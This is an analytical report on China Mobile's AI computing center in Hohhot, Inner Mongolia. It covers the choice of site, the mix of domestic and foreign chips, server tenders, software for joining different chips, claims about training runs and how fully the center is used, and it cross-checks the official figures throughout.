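# China Mobile's Hohhot Intelligent Computing Center

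## Why China Mobile built an AI computing center in Inner Mongolia

China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator, owns an AI computing center on the southern outskirts of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. The center opened in April 2024 in the Horinger New Area, a development zone that has drawn data centers for more than a decade. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, reported at the opening that the center had about 20,000 AI accelerator cards and 6.7 exaFLOPS of computing power, more than any other single AI center run by a telecom operator. It also reported that 85 percent of the center's AI chips were Chinese-made. Much of the interest abroad is in these chips, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI processors to China since 2022. A large cluster of mostly Chinese chips is evidence of how far the country can do without the restricted processors.

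An accelerator card is a processor board designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Huawei Ascend card. Chinese sources usually count computing power in P, short for petaFLOPS. One P is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and 1,000 P make one exaFLOPS, so the center's 6.7 exaFLOPS is 6,700 P, or 6.7 billion billion operations a second. Yicai Global reported the figure as 6.7 billion, which is a billion times too low. Li Guicheng, a deputy general manager of the data center, said in Xinhua's *呼和浩特绿色算力产业发展观察* (2026) that a home computer would need more than 200 years to do what the center does in one second. That is true only if the home computer does about a billion operations a second, and current ones are at least a hundred times faster.

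All these figures are theoretical peaks, which ignore any time the cards spend waiting for data. They also depend on the precision of the arithmetic. The 6.7 exaFLOPS figure is for FP16, or arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, according to a speech by Sun Shaoling, a deputy head of China Mobile's cloud unit, summarized in Huanqiu's *大模型算力爬坡,中国移动打造新型智算能力体系* (2024). To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert computing power into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that does about 0.99 P at dense FP16 ("dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros), so 6.7 exaFLOPS equals roughly 6,800 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead follows the research group Epoch AI in dividing peak speeds at 8-bit precision, so two H100-equivalent figures for the same site can differ.

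An intelligent computing center (智算中心) is a data center built mainly for training and running AI models. Reports often confuse this one with the campus around it, which is the whole China Mobile Hohhot data center site and also contains ordinary cloud and hosting buildings. Guo (2026), in *一个万卡智算集群构建“超级大脑”*, describes a campus of 1,402 mu (about 93 hectares) and a center with about 20,000 cards. Both figures are usable, but dividing one by the other would not give the center's density, because the area is for the whole campus.

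The campus is within the Horinger national data center cluster, which many companies share. Huawei has its own AI site there, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Even allowing for the different conversion, that is around ten times the size of China Mobile's center. A total for "Horinger" or "Hohhot" is therefore a poor guide to the size of China Mobile's center.

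### A campus older than the national program

Horinger had data centers before Beijing gave it a national role. China Telecom, a rival state operator, began work on one there in 2011, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. In 2016, the regional government announced a big-data strategy modeled on that of Guizhou, a southwestern province, and China Mobile's campus went into service.

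Inner Mongolia Daily's *从“中国云谷”到“绿色算力高地”* (2026) gives the full campus plan as 110,000 equipment racks on 1,402 mu (about 93 hectares), with infrastructure investment of around 40 billion yuan. By August 2026 China Mobile had finished 10 buildings with space for 28,900 racks, roughly a quarter of the planned number. The 40 billion yuan covers the whole plan, not just the AI center.

The plan, or at least its description, has also changed. *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Tsinghua University and a research center in Horinger, gives the same land area but 18 buildings, 204,000 standard racks and a little over 15 billion yuan. The rack counts may be compatible, because Chinese statistics normally define a standard rack by its power (2.5 kilowatts), and one densely packed rack can count as several. The investment figures are harder to reconcile. Both sources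 call them infrastructure investment, so either China Mobile more than doubled its planned investment in two years or the later figure covers more. Li and colleagues put the combined cost of the first two phases of construction at about 4 billion yuan.

### East Data West Computing

The campus was already five years old when the national program arrived. East Data West Computing (东数西算) moves computing work from eastern China, where most users are, to hubs with cheaper land and power. It follows a 2021 government plan for computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*. In December 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, approved data center clusters in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou to support Beijing and the big coastal cities (Reuters, *China outlines vision for four mega data centre clusters*, 2021). The NDRC approved the complete layout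 of eight hubs and ten clusters on February 17, 2022 (Wang, *Green Light for Mega Project to Ramp Up Computing Capacity*, 2022), together with the cyberspace administration, the industry ministry and the energy administration (China Daily, *这项大工程正式全面启动了!*, 2022).

| Hub | Clusters | Role in the 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Regional demand |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze Delta demonstration zone, Wuhu | Regional demand |
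| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Regional demand |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Regional demand |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Non-real-time work for the whole country |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Non-real-time work for the whole country |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Non-real-time work for the whole country |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Non-real-time work for the whole country |

Non-real-time work can tolerate delays. The plan's examples are back-office processing, offline analysis, and storage and backup, and the four hubs with plentiful renewable energy are to prioritize this work. For clusters in general, the plan limits one-way network delay to 20 milliseconds. The plan predates the chatbot boom and doesn't mention training AI models, but training fits the non-real-time category well because a run lasts days or weeks and nobody is waiting for an immediate answer.

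Horinger is the western cluster nearest Beijing, and regional officials present it as a base for supporting Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei first, and for less urgent Yangtze delta work second. The Inner Mongolia Department of Science and Technology's *自治区科技厅:加速推进“京津冀蒙”算力一体化协同发展* (2024) makes serving Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei the starting point of the region's computing policy. Under the Inner Mongolia government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024), new large data centers in the region should in principle be built in the Horinger cluster, which the document defines to include the Jining data park in the neighboring city of Ulanqab. Projects elsewhere are no longer eligible for support. These rules came too late to explain China Mobile's choice of site, but they make further building there more attractive.

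China Mobile has its own plan for where to put data centers, which partly overlaps with the government's. The plan, called "4+N+31+X", covers four regions of heavy demand (around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu-Chongqing), N large central sites, 31 provincial sites and X small sites close to users. Its plan for AI, called "N+X", is simpler, with a few large centers for training models and many smaller ones for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

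China Mobile separates training and inference sites for a technical reason. In training, thousands of cards work on one model and constantly exchange results, so they have to be close together, and a slow link or a failed card can hold up all of them. Inference requests are mostly independent and can go to whichever site is near the user. Hohhot is one of the training sites. In the speech that Huanqiu covered, Sun said the network had 12 AI centers in service and 17 exaFLOPS of computing power at FP16. If that total includes Hohhot's 6.7 exaFLOPS, the center made up about two fifths of the company's AI computing power in 2024. But Sun was speaking a few weeks after the announced opening and described Hohhot's capacity as not yet in service, so the share is uncertain.

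### The case for the site

Most accounts list cheap electricity first among the reasons for the location. Xinhua estimates that power makes up more than half of a large data center's operating costs. The quoted prices are similar: 0.32 yuan per kilowatt-hour at the end of 2023 according to Li and colleagues, about 0.35 in Xinhua's report of June 2026, and about 0.36 in Inner Mongolia Daily's *呼和浩特：绿电筑云 算力向新* (2026). Li and colleagues call their figure the lowest in the country, though the margin is small, as they list 0.345 yuan for Zhongwei in Ningxia. Xinhua claims only that Hohhot is among the cheapest of the ten clusters.

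How much Hohhot's cheaper electricity saves depends on the site it is compared with. Inner Mongolia Daily estimates that a training cluster of ten thousand cards uses more than 100 million kilowatt-hours a year and saves about 50 million yuan on electricity. At exactly 100 million kilowatt-hours, that would be a saving of 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, so electricity at the other site would have to cost about 0.86 yuan, more than twice Hohhot's price. The newspaper doesn't name a site with that price. The cluster surely saves money, but 50 million yuan looks like a best case.

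The climate also helps, though sources differ on Hohhot's average annual temperature. Xinhua gives 7.7°C and says outside air can do much of the cooling for about six months a year. Inner Mongolia Daily gives 7°C and more than 200 days, while Li and colleagues give 5.4°C. Zhangbei, in the Zhangjiakou cluster in Hebei, is both colder and closer to Beijing. It averages 2.6°C and can use outside air on more than 300 days a year, according to Li and colleagues. Inner Mongolia Daily also counts Hohhot's altitude of about 1,000 meters as a cooling advantage, which is doubtful because thinner air carries away less heat.

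Inner Mongolia has abundant wind and sun. It generated 270 billion kilowatt-hours from new energy sources in 2025, Xinhua reports, and a 360-megawatt wind and solar project now supplies data centers in the cluster over a dedicated 41-kilometer line. At the end of 2023, renewables supplied 20 percent of the regional grid's electricity, but the data centers of Horinger New Area counted 47 percent of their own electricity as renewable, mostly through contracts to buy green electricity.

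Li and colleagues ranked Horinger first among the areas they assessed for "green computing". They worked with a research center in Horinger, and the first edition of the index bore Horinger's name, so the ranking deserves less weight than the power prices and temperatures behind it. Hohhot is near the top on power prices and respectable on climate, and it is a few hundred kilometers from Beijing. China Mobile also had a campus there with power, fiber and mostly empty land, which was a strong reason to build the new center next to its existing ones. No published account explains how the company weighed these factors.

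### The link to Beijing

Data takes 3.5 milliseconds to travel one way between Hohhot and Beijing, according to Securities Times' *全球运营商最大单体智算中心扩容项目在内蒙古竣工* and Guo. China Mobile uses this figure to answer the usual objection to computing in western China, which is distance. Both sources attribute the figure to the company's 400G optical backbone, a long-distance fiber network that carries 400 gigabits a second on each channel.

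The 3.5-millisecond figure is plausible. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so it can cover at most 700 kilometers of cable in that time. Beijing is roughly 400 kilometers from Hohhot in a straight line, but cables follow roads and railways, and the equipment along them adds a little delay. A round trip would then take 7 milliseconds, which contradicts an official of the new area who told Xinhua that a mobile gamer's command travels from Beijing to the grassland and back in under 5. The official was probably quoting a one-way figure, since Inner Mongolia Daily gives the delay as under 5 milliseconds to the Beijing area and up to 20 to the Yangtze delta and Guangdong.

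A delay of a few milliseconds to Beijing hardly matters for training, because the exchanges that have to be fast take place between cards inside the center. The outside link mainly has to carry a lot of data. One 400-gigabit channel at full speed would move a petabyte, a large training collection, in about five and a half hours. The delay hardly matters for most inference either. A chatbot typically takes some tenths of a second to begin its reply, so a user will not notice 7 milliseconds more.

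Guo also writes that the short delay lets high-frequency trading run in Hohhot. This is very hard to believe, because high-frequency traders compete in microseconds and pay to place their servers in or beside the exchange's own data center. An order from Hohhot would take 3,500 microseconds to reach Beijing, and a rival's server next to the exchange would have acted on the same price long before then. China's main stock exchanges are in Shanghai and Shenzhen, which are much farther from Hohhot than Beijing is. The government's 2021 plan assigns high-frequency trading to data centers inside cities, with a delay limit of 10 milliseconds. Hohhot's link to Beijing would meet that limit, but the limit is a planning guideline and doesn't show how fast a trader must be to compete. Horinger does host slower financial work, such as backup data centers for several of the big state banks.

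Securities Times, relaying Inner Mongolia Daily, also reports that 90 percent of the computing power serves Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, which fits the role officials have given the cluster. The figure describes only where the customers are, so most of the center's cards could still be idle. The report does not define the share, which could refer to hours used, contracted capacity or something else, and it applies the figure to the whole campus, including new buildings not yet in operation. China Mobile itself may be one of the Beijing customers, since it has its headquarters there and trains its own Jiutian models in Hohhot.

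## What opened in 2024 and which chips it uses

China Mobile announced on April 28, 2024 that the center had gone into operation, but part of it was probably not running yet. Sun still spoke of its capacity in the future tense several weeks later, and Science and Technology Daily (2024) gives June 28 as the official launch date for all its clusters, which are groups of accelerator cards wired together to share one job.

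At the end of June, the Hohhot center made up about a third of China Mobile's AI computing power, which Science and Technology Daily puts at 19.6 exaFLOPS across 13 centers. Sun's total of 17 exaFLOPS for 12 centers probably already included most of Hohhot's 6.7 exaFLOPS, since adding all of it would have brought the total to at least 23.7, well above the newspaper's figure.

In the same article, the reporter puts the number of cards at 19,000 and quotes Meng Fanyue, an engineer at the site, as saying "about 20,000", which is presumably the same figure rounded up. The reporter adds that the building looks like the eight older data centers around it but has ten times their combined computing power. That comparison is a poor measure of the center's size because it sets AI cards against ordinary processors, which do a different kind of work.

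### Speed per card

A total of 6,700 P across 20,000 cards averages 0.335 P per card, or 335 trillion operations a second. With 19,000 cards, the average is 353 trillion. Both averages are close to the advertised speeds of cards that Chinese operators could plausibly have bought in 2023.

| Card | Maker | Peak speed at dense FP16 (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Average card in the center | Several | 335 to 353 |
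| Ascend 910B | Huawei | About 280 to 400, depending on version |
| A100 | Nvidia | 312 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 989 |
| Tiangai 100 | Iluvatar CoreX | 147 |
| Kunlun 2 | Baidu | 128 |

The average card is about as fast as Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, and about a third as fast as an H100. Cards as slow as the Tiangai 100 are probably a small minority. If they made up a quarter of the total, the rest would have to average almost 400 trillion operations a second, which is the very top of the Ascend range.

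The conversion to about 6,800 H100s is rough at best, and Epoch AI warns in its dataset notes that H100-equivalents are not "a well defined measurement". Epoch AI divides by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its FP16 speed, so the announced FP16 figure alone would give only about 3,400 H100s. If the center's cards also double their speed at 8 bits, as the A100 does, the result is again about 6,800. The public can't use Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* to check the center itself, because the dataset removes names and links from the Chinese entries and rounds their values to one significant figure.

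The center's 20,000 cards would also not be interchangeable with 6,800 real H100s. Cards that train one model have to wait for each other, so the slowest card limits the rest. If an engineer joined 1,000 cards of 320 trillion operations a second to 1,000 Tiangai 100s and gave every card the same amount of work, the combined peak would be 467 P, but the job could run at no more than 294 P because the faster cards would spend more than half their time waiting. Giving the faster cards more work helps, but the right balance is hard to find. Memory and network links also differ between makers, and because the software differs too, a program written for one maker's cards needs rework before it runs on another's. China Mobile has developed software to join different chips, without which the center is better thought of as several separate machines with their peak speeds added together.

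### The largest center and the largest cluster

China Mobile calls its Hohhot center the largest single intelligent computing center of any telecom operator in the world. Li and Yuan (2025) repeat the claim in *Inner Mongolia leads way in green computing, data storage*, published a year after the opening. Sun in 2024 and Xinhua in June 2026 give a narrower version that covers only liquid-cooled centers.

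The words "telecom operator" matter more because they exclude cloud and internet companies, as well as Huawei, whose site in the same Horinger cluster is far bigger. They also exclude a nearby center run by Inner Mongolia Zhongke Supercomputing Technology, which Li and Yuan list at 20,000 P, three times the Hohhot figure. The China Mobile center therefore may not have been the largest AI center even in its own development zone, though Li and Yuan don't give the precision for the 20,000 P figure, so the real gap could be smaller.

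China Mobile soon had another center of almost the same size. China Daily's *China's largest AI computing center to be launched in Harbin* (2024) reports that the company was to open a center in Harbin, in the far northeast, on August 30, 2024, with 18,000 cards and 6.6 exaFLOPS. The headline appears to give Harbin the title that Hohhot had held for four months, although Harbin had fewer cards and slightly less computing power. The article itself claims only that Harbin had the most computing power of any single cluster in the country and the largest network of domestic equipment.

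Hohhot's cards, by contrast, form more than one cluster, since Science and Technology Daily refers to "all" the clusters going live. So Harbin is the larger cluster, even though Hohhot is the larger center. The distinction hardly matters to a customer renting a few hundred cards, but it matters a great deal to one training a very large model, because the number of cards that can work together limits the size of the job.

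*云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at China Mobile and its subsidiaries, gives an idea of what a single cluster of this size requires. The cluster it describes has 18,432 domestic neural processing units, a common name for AI chips that are not GPUs. The abstract doesn't name the site, but the number fits Harbin and would be an odd match for Hohhot, which uses chips from several makers. Much of the work went into the network. By their own measurements, the engineers kept the load on different links within 10 percent of an even balance and reached more than 35 gigabytes a second in all-reduce, the operation in which cards pool their results after each step. They also report halving the time that a training run needs to resume from a saved copy.

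### The chip makers

China Daily's *Hohhot's three intelligent computing centers deploy DeepSeek* lists four families of Chinese chips that the center supports: Ascend, Biren, Tianshu and Kunlun. It does not give each family's share, and the center could support a chip while having very few of them. The list may also be incomplete, because Sun said in 2024 that China Mobile had adapted its software to six GPU makers, though he was speaking of the whole network.

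Ascend is the AI chip line of the telecom equipment company Huawei and the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Tianshu is short for Tianshu Zhixin, a company that uses the English name Iluvatar CoreX and makes general-purpose GPUs for training and inference. Kunlun chips come from Kunlunxin, in which the search company Baidu holds 59 percent, according to The Standard's *Baidu chip design unit Kunlunxin wins over 1 billion yuan orders*. Those orders came from China Mobile's suppliers, but well after the Hohhot center opened.

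Besides Huawei, Biren is the only chipmaker whose role at the center is reasonably easy to trace. MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025) confirms that China Mobile uses Biren's GPUs in Hohhot. Zhang Wen, a former president of the AI company SenseTime, founded Biren in Shanghai in 2019, and the United States put the company on a trade restriction list in 2023, according to Fortune's *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (2026).

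Biren probably supplied a small share of the center's chips. It first earned revenue from its computing products in 2023, and its 2024 revenue was 336.8 million yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO*. The tender described below suggests that China Mobile was then paying around 250,000 yuan per card for AI servers. At that price, Biren's entire 2024 revenue would cover fewer than 1,400 cards, or 7 percent of the center's total. Biren's cards may have cost less, but Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) also suggests a small role, since it presents deployments on the scale of a thousand cards as a threshold the company crossed in 2025.

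### Server purchases

Yicai reports that China Mobile bought 2,454 AI servers in its 2023–2024 tender for intelligent computing centers. At the usual eight cards per server, that would be 19,632 cards, which is close to the Hohhot total. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the tender was for the company's AI centers in general, and it had a dozen of them. China Mobile must also have had other sources of cards, since its 17 exaFLOPS would need about 50,000 cards at Hohhot's average performance per card.

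About half of those servers have a traceable origin. Chen and Liu (2024), in *中移动公布191亿AI服务器大单，高度重视AI算力投资机会*, a brokerage note, report that one part of the tender, package 12, covered 1,250 servers, or about 10,000 cards. The winning bidders were these:

| Bidder | Share of package 12 | Approximate number of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Kunlun Technology | 40.96% | 512 |
| Huakun Zhenyu | 30.08% | 376 |
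| FiberHome | 20.48% | 256 |
| Digital China | 8.48% | 106 |

Kunlun Technology is a Huawei partner, separate from Baidu's similarly named Kunlunxin. MLex identifies it and Huakun Zhenyu as suppliers of Ascend servers in a later China Mobile tender. Digital China's KunTai servers also use Ascend chips, and FiberHome owns Yangtze Computing, which MLex also lists as a Huawei partner. Package 12 therefore looks like an entirely Ascend purchase. Together with the average speed per card, this makes Ascend the most likely to account for the largest share of the Hohhot center, though the tender does not show where the servers went.

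Digital China bid 2.47 billion yuan before tax, according to its May 2024 award notice. That is just under 2 million yuan per server if the bid was for the whole package. The timing makes any link with Hohhot less certain, because the notice came more than three weeks after the center's announced opening and Digital China had not yet signed a contract. Its servers could have arrived in time for the full launch on June 28, but with little time to spare.

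Shenzhou Kuntai, the Digital China subsidiary that makes KunTai servers, says in its marketing that it supplied more than 400 of them to train China Mobile's Jiutian models. It names Hohhot and Guiyang as examples of cities where China Mobile has built centers, but doesn't say which site received the servers. The marketing has encouraged the idea that they went to Hohhot, which is a reasonable guess because China Mobile trains Jiutian there.

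Most of these servers, however, probably did not hold the original 20,000 cards, because Digital China's share of package 12 was only about 106 servers. A framework agreement signed in August 2024 then gave it 842 of the 7,994 servers in China Mobile's 2024–2025 tender. The order of 400-odd servers could fall under that agreement, which began when the Hohhot center was already in full operation. If the servers did go to Hohhot, they were probably a later addition or a replacement.

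### What counts as Chinese-made

Yicai reports that 85 percent of the AI chips are domestic, while Science and Technology Daily reports that domestic chips supply "over 85 percent" of the computing power. These two shares can differ widely, depending on how fast the foreign cards are. If 15 percent of 20,000 cards are foreign, those 3,000 cards would supply about 0.94 exaFLOPS if they were A100s, leaving a domestic share of 86 percent by computing power. If they were as fast as H100s, they would supply almost 3 exaFLOPS, and the domestic share would fall to 56 percent.

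If both versions are correct, the foreign cards are about as fast as the Chinese ones, which suggests something like the A100. But one reporter may have reworded the other measure, in which case there could be as few as 1,000 foreign cards, each as fast as an H100.

Neither Yicai nor Xinhua names the makers of the foreign cards, but Nvidia is the obvious candidate. MLex reports that state telecom companies occasionally bought foreign chips to meet customer demand, and China Mobile was using them elsewhere. *China Mobile launches Beijing computing power center* (Liu, 2024) reports that the company's Beijing center, which opened in June 2024, had nearly 4,000 cards, 33 percent of them domestic. The remaining 2,700 or so were foreign, nearly as many as in Hohhot, although the Beijing site is a fifth of the size.

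China Mobile could have bought such cards legally. In August 2022 the United States began requiring licenses to sell the A100 and H100 to China, and in October it added the controls to its general export rules. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had the same peak FP16 speeds but slower links between cards, and the United States restricted those as well in October 2023. A company that had bought A100s before August 2022 or A800s before October 2023 was free to keep using them but could not easily buy more. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had less than half the A100's FP16 speed, and the United States restricted it too in April 2025.

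By June 2026 the domestic share had risen to more than 89 percent, according to Xinhua, which still gives the totals as about 20,000 cards and 6.7 exaFLOPS. China Mobile can't have reached that share just by adding Chinese cards, because with 3,000 foreign cards still in place, the total would have had to grow to more than 27,000. Replacing about 800 foreign cards with Chinese ones would be enough, and the change wouldn't show in such rounded totals. The four-point difference could also come from measuring the share by computing power instead of by number of chips.

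Both percentages depend on what "Chinese-made" means. Chinese companies designed the chips but may not have manufactured them. In 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a processor made by Taiwan's TSMC, even though US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Huawei also has 910B processors made by SMIC in mainland China, and the origin of those in Hohhot is unknown. The chips also depend on foreign suppliers for the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company made almost all the world's supply of this memory when China Mobile was building the center, and the United States did not restrict its sale to China until December 2024.

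## How the center is run and how fully it is used

The mix of chips makes the center harder to run than one with 20,000 identical cards. China Mobile has published several technical results since the opening, most in October 2026, and they are largely believable. It has said much less about how many of the cards customers use.

### Software for mixed chips

Every chipmaker supplies its own driver (the software through which a server controls a card), programming tools and communication library, which moves data between cards. Nvidia's programming tools are called CUDA, and Huawei's are called CANN. Communication libraries from different makers normally can't exchange data, which is a serious obstacle in training. Guo blames the lack of a common standard for low utilization in mixed clusters.

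China Mobile deals with these differences at two levels. The lower one is COCA, short for Compute On Chip Architecture. Intel (2022), in a white paper on edge computing, described it as a way to move network and storage work onto dedicated circuits. By 2024 the name also covered standard interfaces for operators, the basic steps of a neural network, such as multiplying two matrices. In the speech that Huanqiu summarized, Sun said the company had defined over 400 of these interfaces. With a standard interface, a developer can write one instruction, and the software finds the version for the card in use.

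The higher level is the Jiutian platform, which has the same name as the company's AI models. It manages the different brands of card together and assigns jobs to them. This is the only platform Guo mentions as running at Hohhot, though COCA presumably runs there too.

Assigning separate jobs to different brands of card is much easier than training one model on several brands at once. A scheduler can put one customer's training run on 2,000 Ascend cards and another's on 500 Biren cards, and the two groups never have to exchange data. Guo's account of Hohhot supports only this kind of scheduling. Tang Xuwen, who heads computing operations at China Mobile's Inner Mongolia branch, compares the mixed cards to a "joint fleet", which could mean either separate jobs or joint training.

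China Mobile has software for training AI models on a mix of chip brands. China Electronics News (2025), in *中国移动围绕三大方向发布算力网络十大策源技术*, reports that the software supports chips from five makers and reaches a speed-up ratio of 94.5 percent. It gives faster cards more of the work. A separate tool moves applications between the chips of seven makers. The newspaper does not link either result to Hohhot or say how many cards the mixed training used. The number matters because a high ratio is far easier to reach with dozens of cards than with thousands.

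### What the cards are used for

China Mobile's Jiutian models and other Chinese models train at the center day and night, according to Xinhua. A Jiutian model with 200 billion parameters may have been trained there. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, reports that China Mobile trained this model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The report gives only the cluster's size, about ten thousand domestic cards or more, so the site could be Hohhot or Harbin.

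By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or about 1.8 × 10^25 operations for this model. The whole Hohhot center would need about 78 days to train it at 40 percent of peak speed. Training would take less time if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do. Four or five 78-day runs would occupy the whole center for about a year.

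The center also does inference. China Daily reported that China Mobile's cloud service began offering DeepSeek's models there in February 2025. The largest has 671 billion parameters, but one copy fits on a few dozen cards. The service could therefore take up a tiny part of the center or thousands of cards, depending on how many people use it.

Guo lists three more specialized models: one that interprets conditions in oil and gas wells, a campus assistant that answers questions and helps with research, and one that grades and prices forage grass. These show that the center's work is varied, but they are weaker evidence that it uses much of its capacity. CAICT considers a center of around 100 P sufficient to train or adapt models with up to tens of billions of parameters, and 100 P is 1.5 percent of Hohhot's announced capacity. The forage grass model is almost certainly within that size range,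 though the oil and gas model may be larger.

China Mobile has worked with Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, on a newer confidential model service that charges for tokens instead of card time, Inner Mongolia Daily reported in August 2026. Customers who rent cards pay even when they leave them idle, but under token pricing China Mobile earns money only when the cards process requests, so it has a stronger reason to keep them busy.

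The campus has more than 100 customers in government, finance, the internet industry and other fields, but many of them may use only its ordinary cloud and hosting buildings.

### How well training scales

Tang told Guo that the cluster has a linear speed-up ratio above 90 percent. The ratio compares the speed gained from adding cards with the gain that perfect scaling would give:

linear speed-up ratio = (speed with N cards ÷ speed with n cards) ÷ (N ÷ n)

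Going from 1,000 to 10,000 cards would ideally make training ten times as fast. If the speedup is 90 percent of that ideal, training becomes nine times as fast, a loss equivalent to 1,000 cards. Most of this loss usually comes from communication between cards. Xu, Fan and Yao (2025) warn in the China Mobile white paper *中国移动云智算新一代网络基础设施白皮书* that losing 1 percent of data packets can cut communication speed by more than half.

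A ratio above 90 percent is good but not unusual. CAICT says a fast network can achieve it, and reports 91 percent for clusters from the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads on models with 70 to 130 billion parameters. Tang's figure would be more useful if it included the starting size of the cluster. If engineers lose 10 percent of efficiency going from one server to 1,000 cards and another 10 percent going from 1,000 to 10,000, the ratio is 90 percent for each step but 81 percent for the whole expansion.

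The ratio also doesn't measure how fast the cards run in the small group. At a ratio of 90 percent, cards that reach 30 percent of their peak in a small group would reach 27 percent in a large one, so they would be slow at both sizes even though they scale well.

### The 22-day training run

Guo reports that the longest uninterrupted training run on the cluster lasted 22 days, but does not say how many cards it used. Using more cards makes an interruption more likely, because any card can fail and one failure normally stops the whole job. Engineers then go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeat the work done since.

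Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models gives an older but detailed comparison. During 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned. That is about one unplanned interruption every three hours, or one per 50,000 hours of card time. At that rate, a 22-day run would have about 10 unplanned interruptions on 1,000 cards and about 100 on 10,000.

A large run at Hohhot with no failures would therefore require hardware far more reliable than Meta's, which is very unlikely. "Uninterrupted" more probably means that the software restarted the job automatically whenever a card failed. Sun made a similar claim for China Mobile's platform in 2024: more than 20 days of stable training on a thousand cards, with restarts within minutes after common faults. If the 22-day run also used about a thousand cards, the company had made little progress in two years.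 A 22-day run on 10,000 cards would be a much greater achievement.

The claim still has some value if the run restarted automatically after failures. Meta's run did useful work more than 90 percent of the time despite interruptions. If 100 failures at Hohhot each stopped work for half an hour, the run would lose about 50 of its 528 hours. The share of time spent on useful work would measure reliability better than the length of the longest run, but China Mobile does not seem to have published it for Hohhot.

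### How full the center is

Neither China Mobile nor the state media that cover the center appear to have published its utilization rate. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) distinguishes five meanings of "utilization", but four measures are enough to sort most of the published figures.

| Measure | What it compares | Nearest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | Racks with equipment and all racks | 81% on the campus; about 76% across Horinger New Area |
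| Cards rented | Card-hours sold and card-hours available | None for the center or the campus |
| Time busy | Hours spent working and all hours | 25 to 40% server utilization at large Chinese AI centers |
| Share of peak arithmetic | Useful operations and the theoretical maximum | 40 to 50% counts as good in training |

Chinese officials often use "utilization" to mean the number of racks in use divided by the total, which is how a Beijing city government glossary, *名词解释*, defines it for data centers. In August 2026, China Mobile had equipment in 23,400 of the campus's 28,900 racks, or 81 percent, according to Inner Mongolia Daily. That is slightly above the roughly 76 percent for all of Horinger New Area that Epoch AI uses in its estimate of Huawei's site. Neither rate separates AI racks from ordinary ones, and a filled rack can hold servers that nobody is using.

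The 25 to 40 percent range comes from *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary by Guo Jin (2026), who is not the Guo cited above. Guo Jin writes that centers with ten thousand cards or more generally fill over 70 percent of their racks but use only 25 to 40 percent of their server capacity. These centers are the closest comparison by size, but the figures don't measure Hohhot itself. Guo Jin also reports that centers with Nvidia or Ascend chips are almost fully booked, while most of those with lesser-known brands stand idle. Hohhot has both Ascend cards and lesser-known brands, so its Ascend cards could be busy while the others sit idle.

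Guo Jin reports that China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services grew 130.1 percent in the first half of 2026. Demand is clearly rising, but the figure covers the whole company, which was also adding capacity.

Some other operators publish a utilization rate. CAICT reports that a center in Ningbo, on the east coast, uses more than 80 percent of its computing power. China Mobile must know how many of its Hohhot cards are rented and how long they work, but it has not published these figures. Without them, the technical results are less useful for judging the center's value to customers, though their absence is not evidence that the cards are idle.

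### Idle AI centers elsewhere in China

China had more than 500 AI centers in use by June 2026 and almost 400 more under construction or planned, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). The server maker Inspur estimated average utilization at about 30 percent. Huxiu describes a park in western China where a new hall for 100,000 domestic cards had filled less than 20 percent of its racks. Alibaba's chief executive, however, said that almost none of the cards in its cloud servers were idle.

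The national averages are easy to misread. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) reports a figure of 30 percent, which Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent's cloud business, gets by multiplying a load factor of 0.5 by an efficiency factor of 0.6. The efficiency factor measures how fast the cards run when they have work. Huxiu concludes that 70 percent of the computing power is idle, but by Zhang's numbers only half of it is. At that efficiency, a center with every card fully loaded would still reach only 60 percent.

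CAICT sets an even lower bar for training, counting 40 to 50 percent of peak arithmetic speed as fairly good. A well-run center with every card in use could therefore have a utilization figure not far above the one Huxiu calls a bubble. At Hohhot, that level would give about 2.7 to 3.4 exaFLOPS of useful work if all the cards trained at once.

Another widely quoted usage rate, 36.8 percent, comes from CAICT data for 2025, when customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion card-hours supplied. This rate can cover only a small part of the country's cards, because about 430,000 cards could supply 3.8 billion hours in a year, and Chinese customers bought more than 2.7 million accelerator cards in 2024 alone, according to market data that CAICT quotes. A JPMorgan report's figure of up to 80 percent idle has the least bearing on Hohhot because, as Guancha points out, it refers to data centers of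 every kind.

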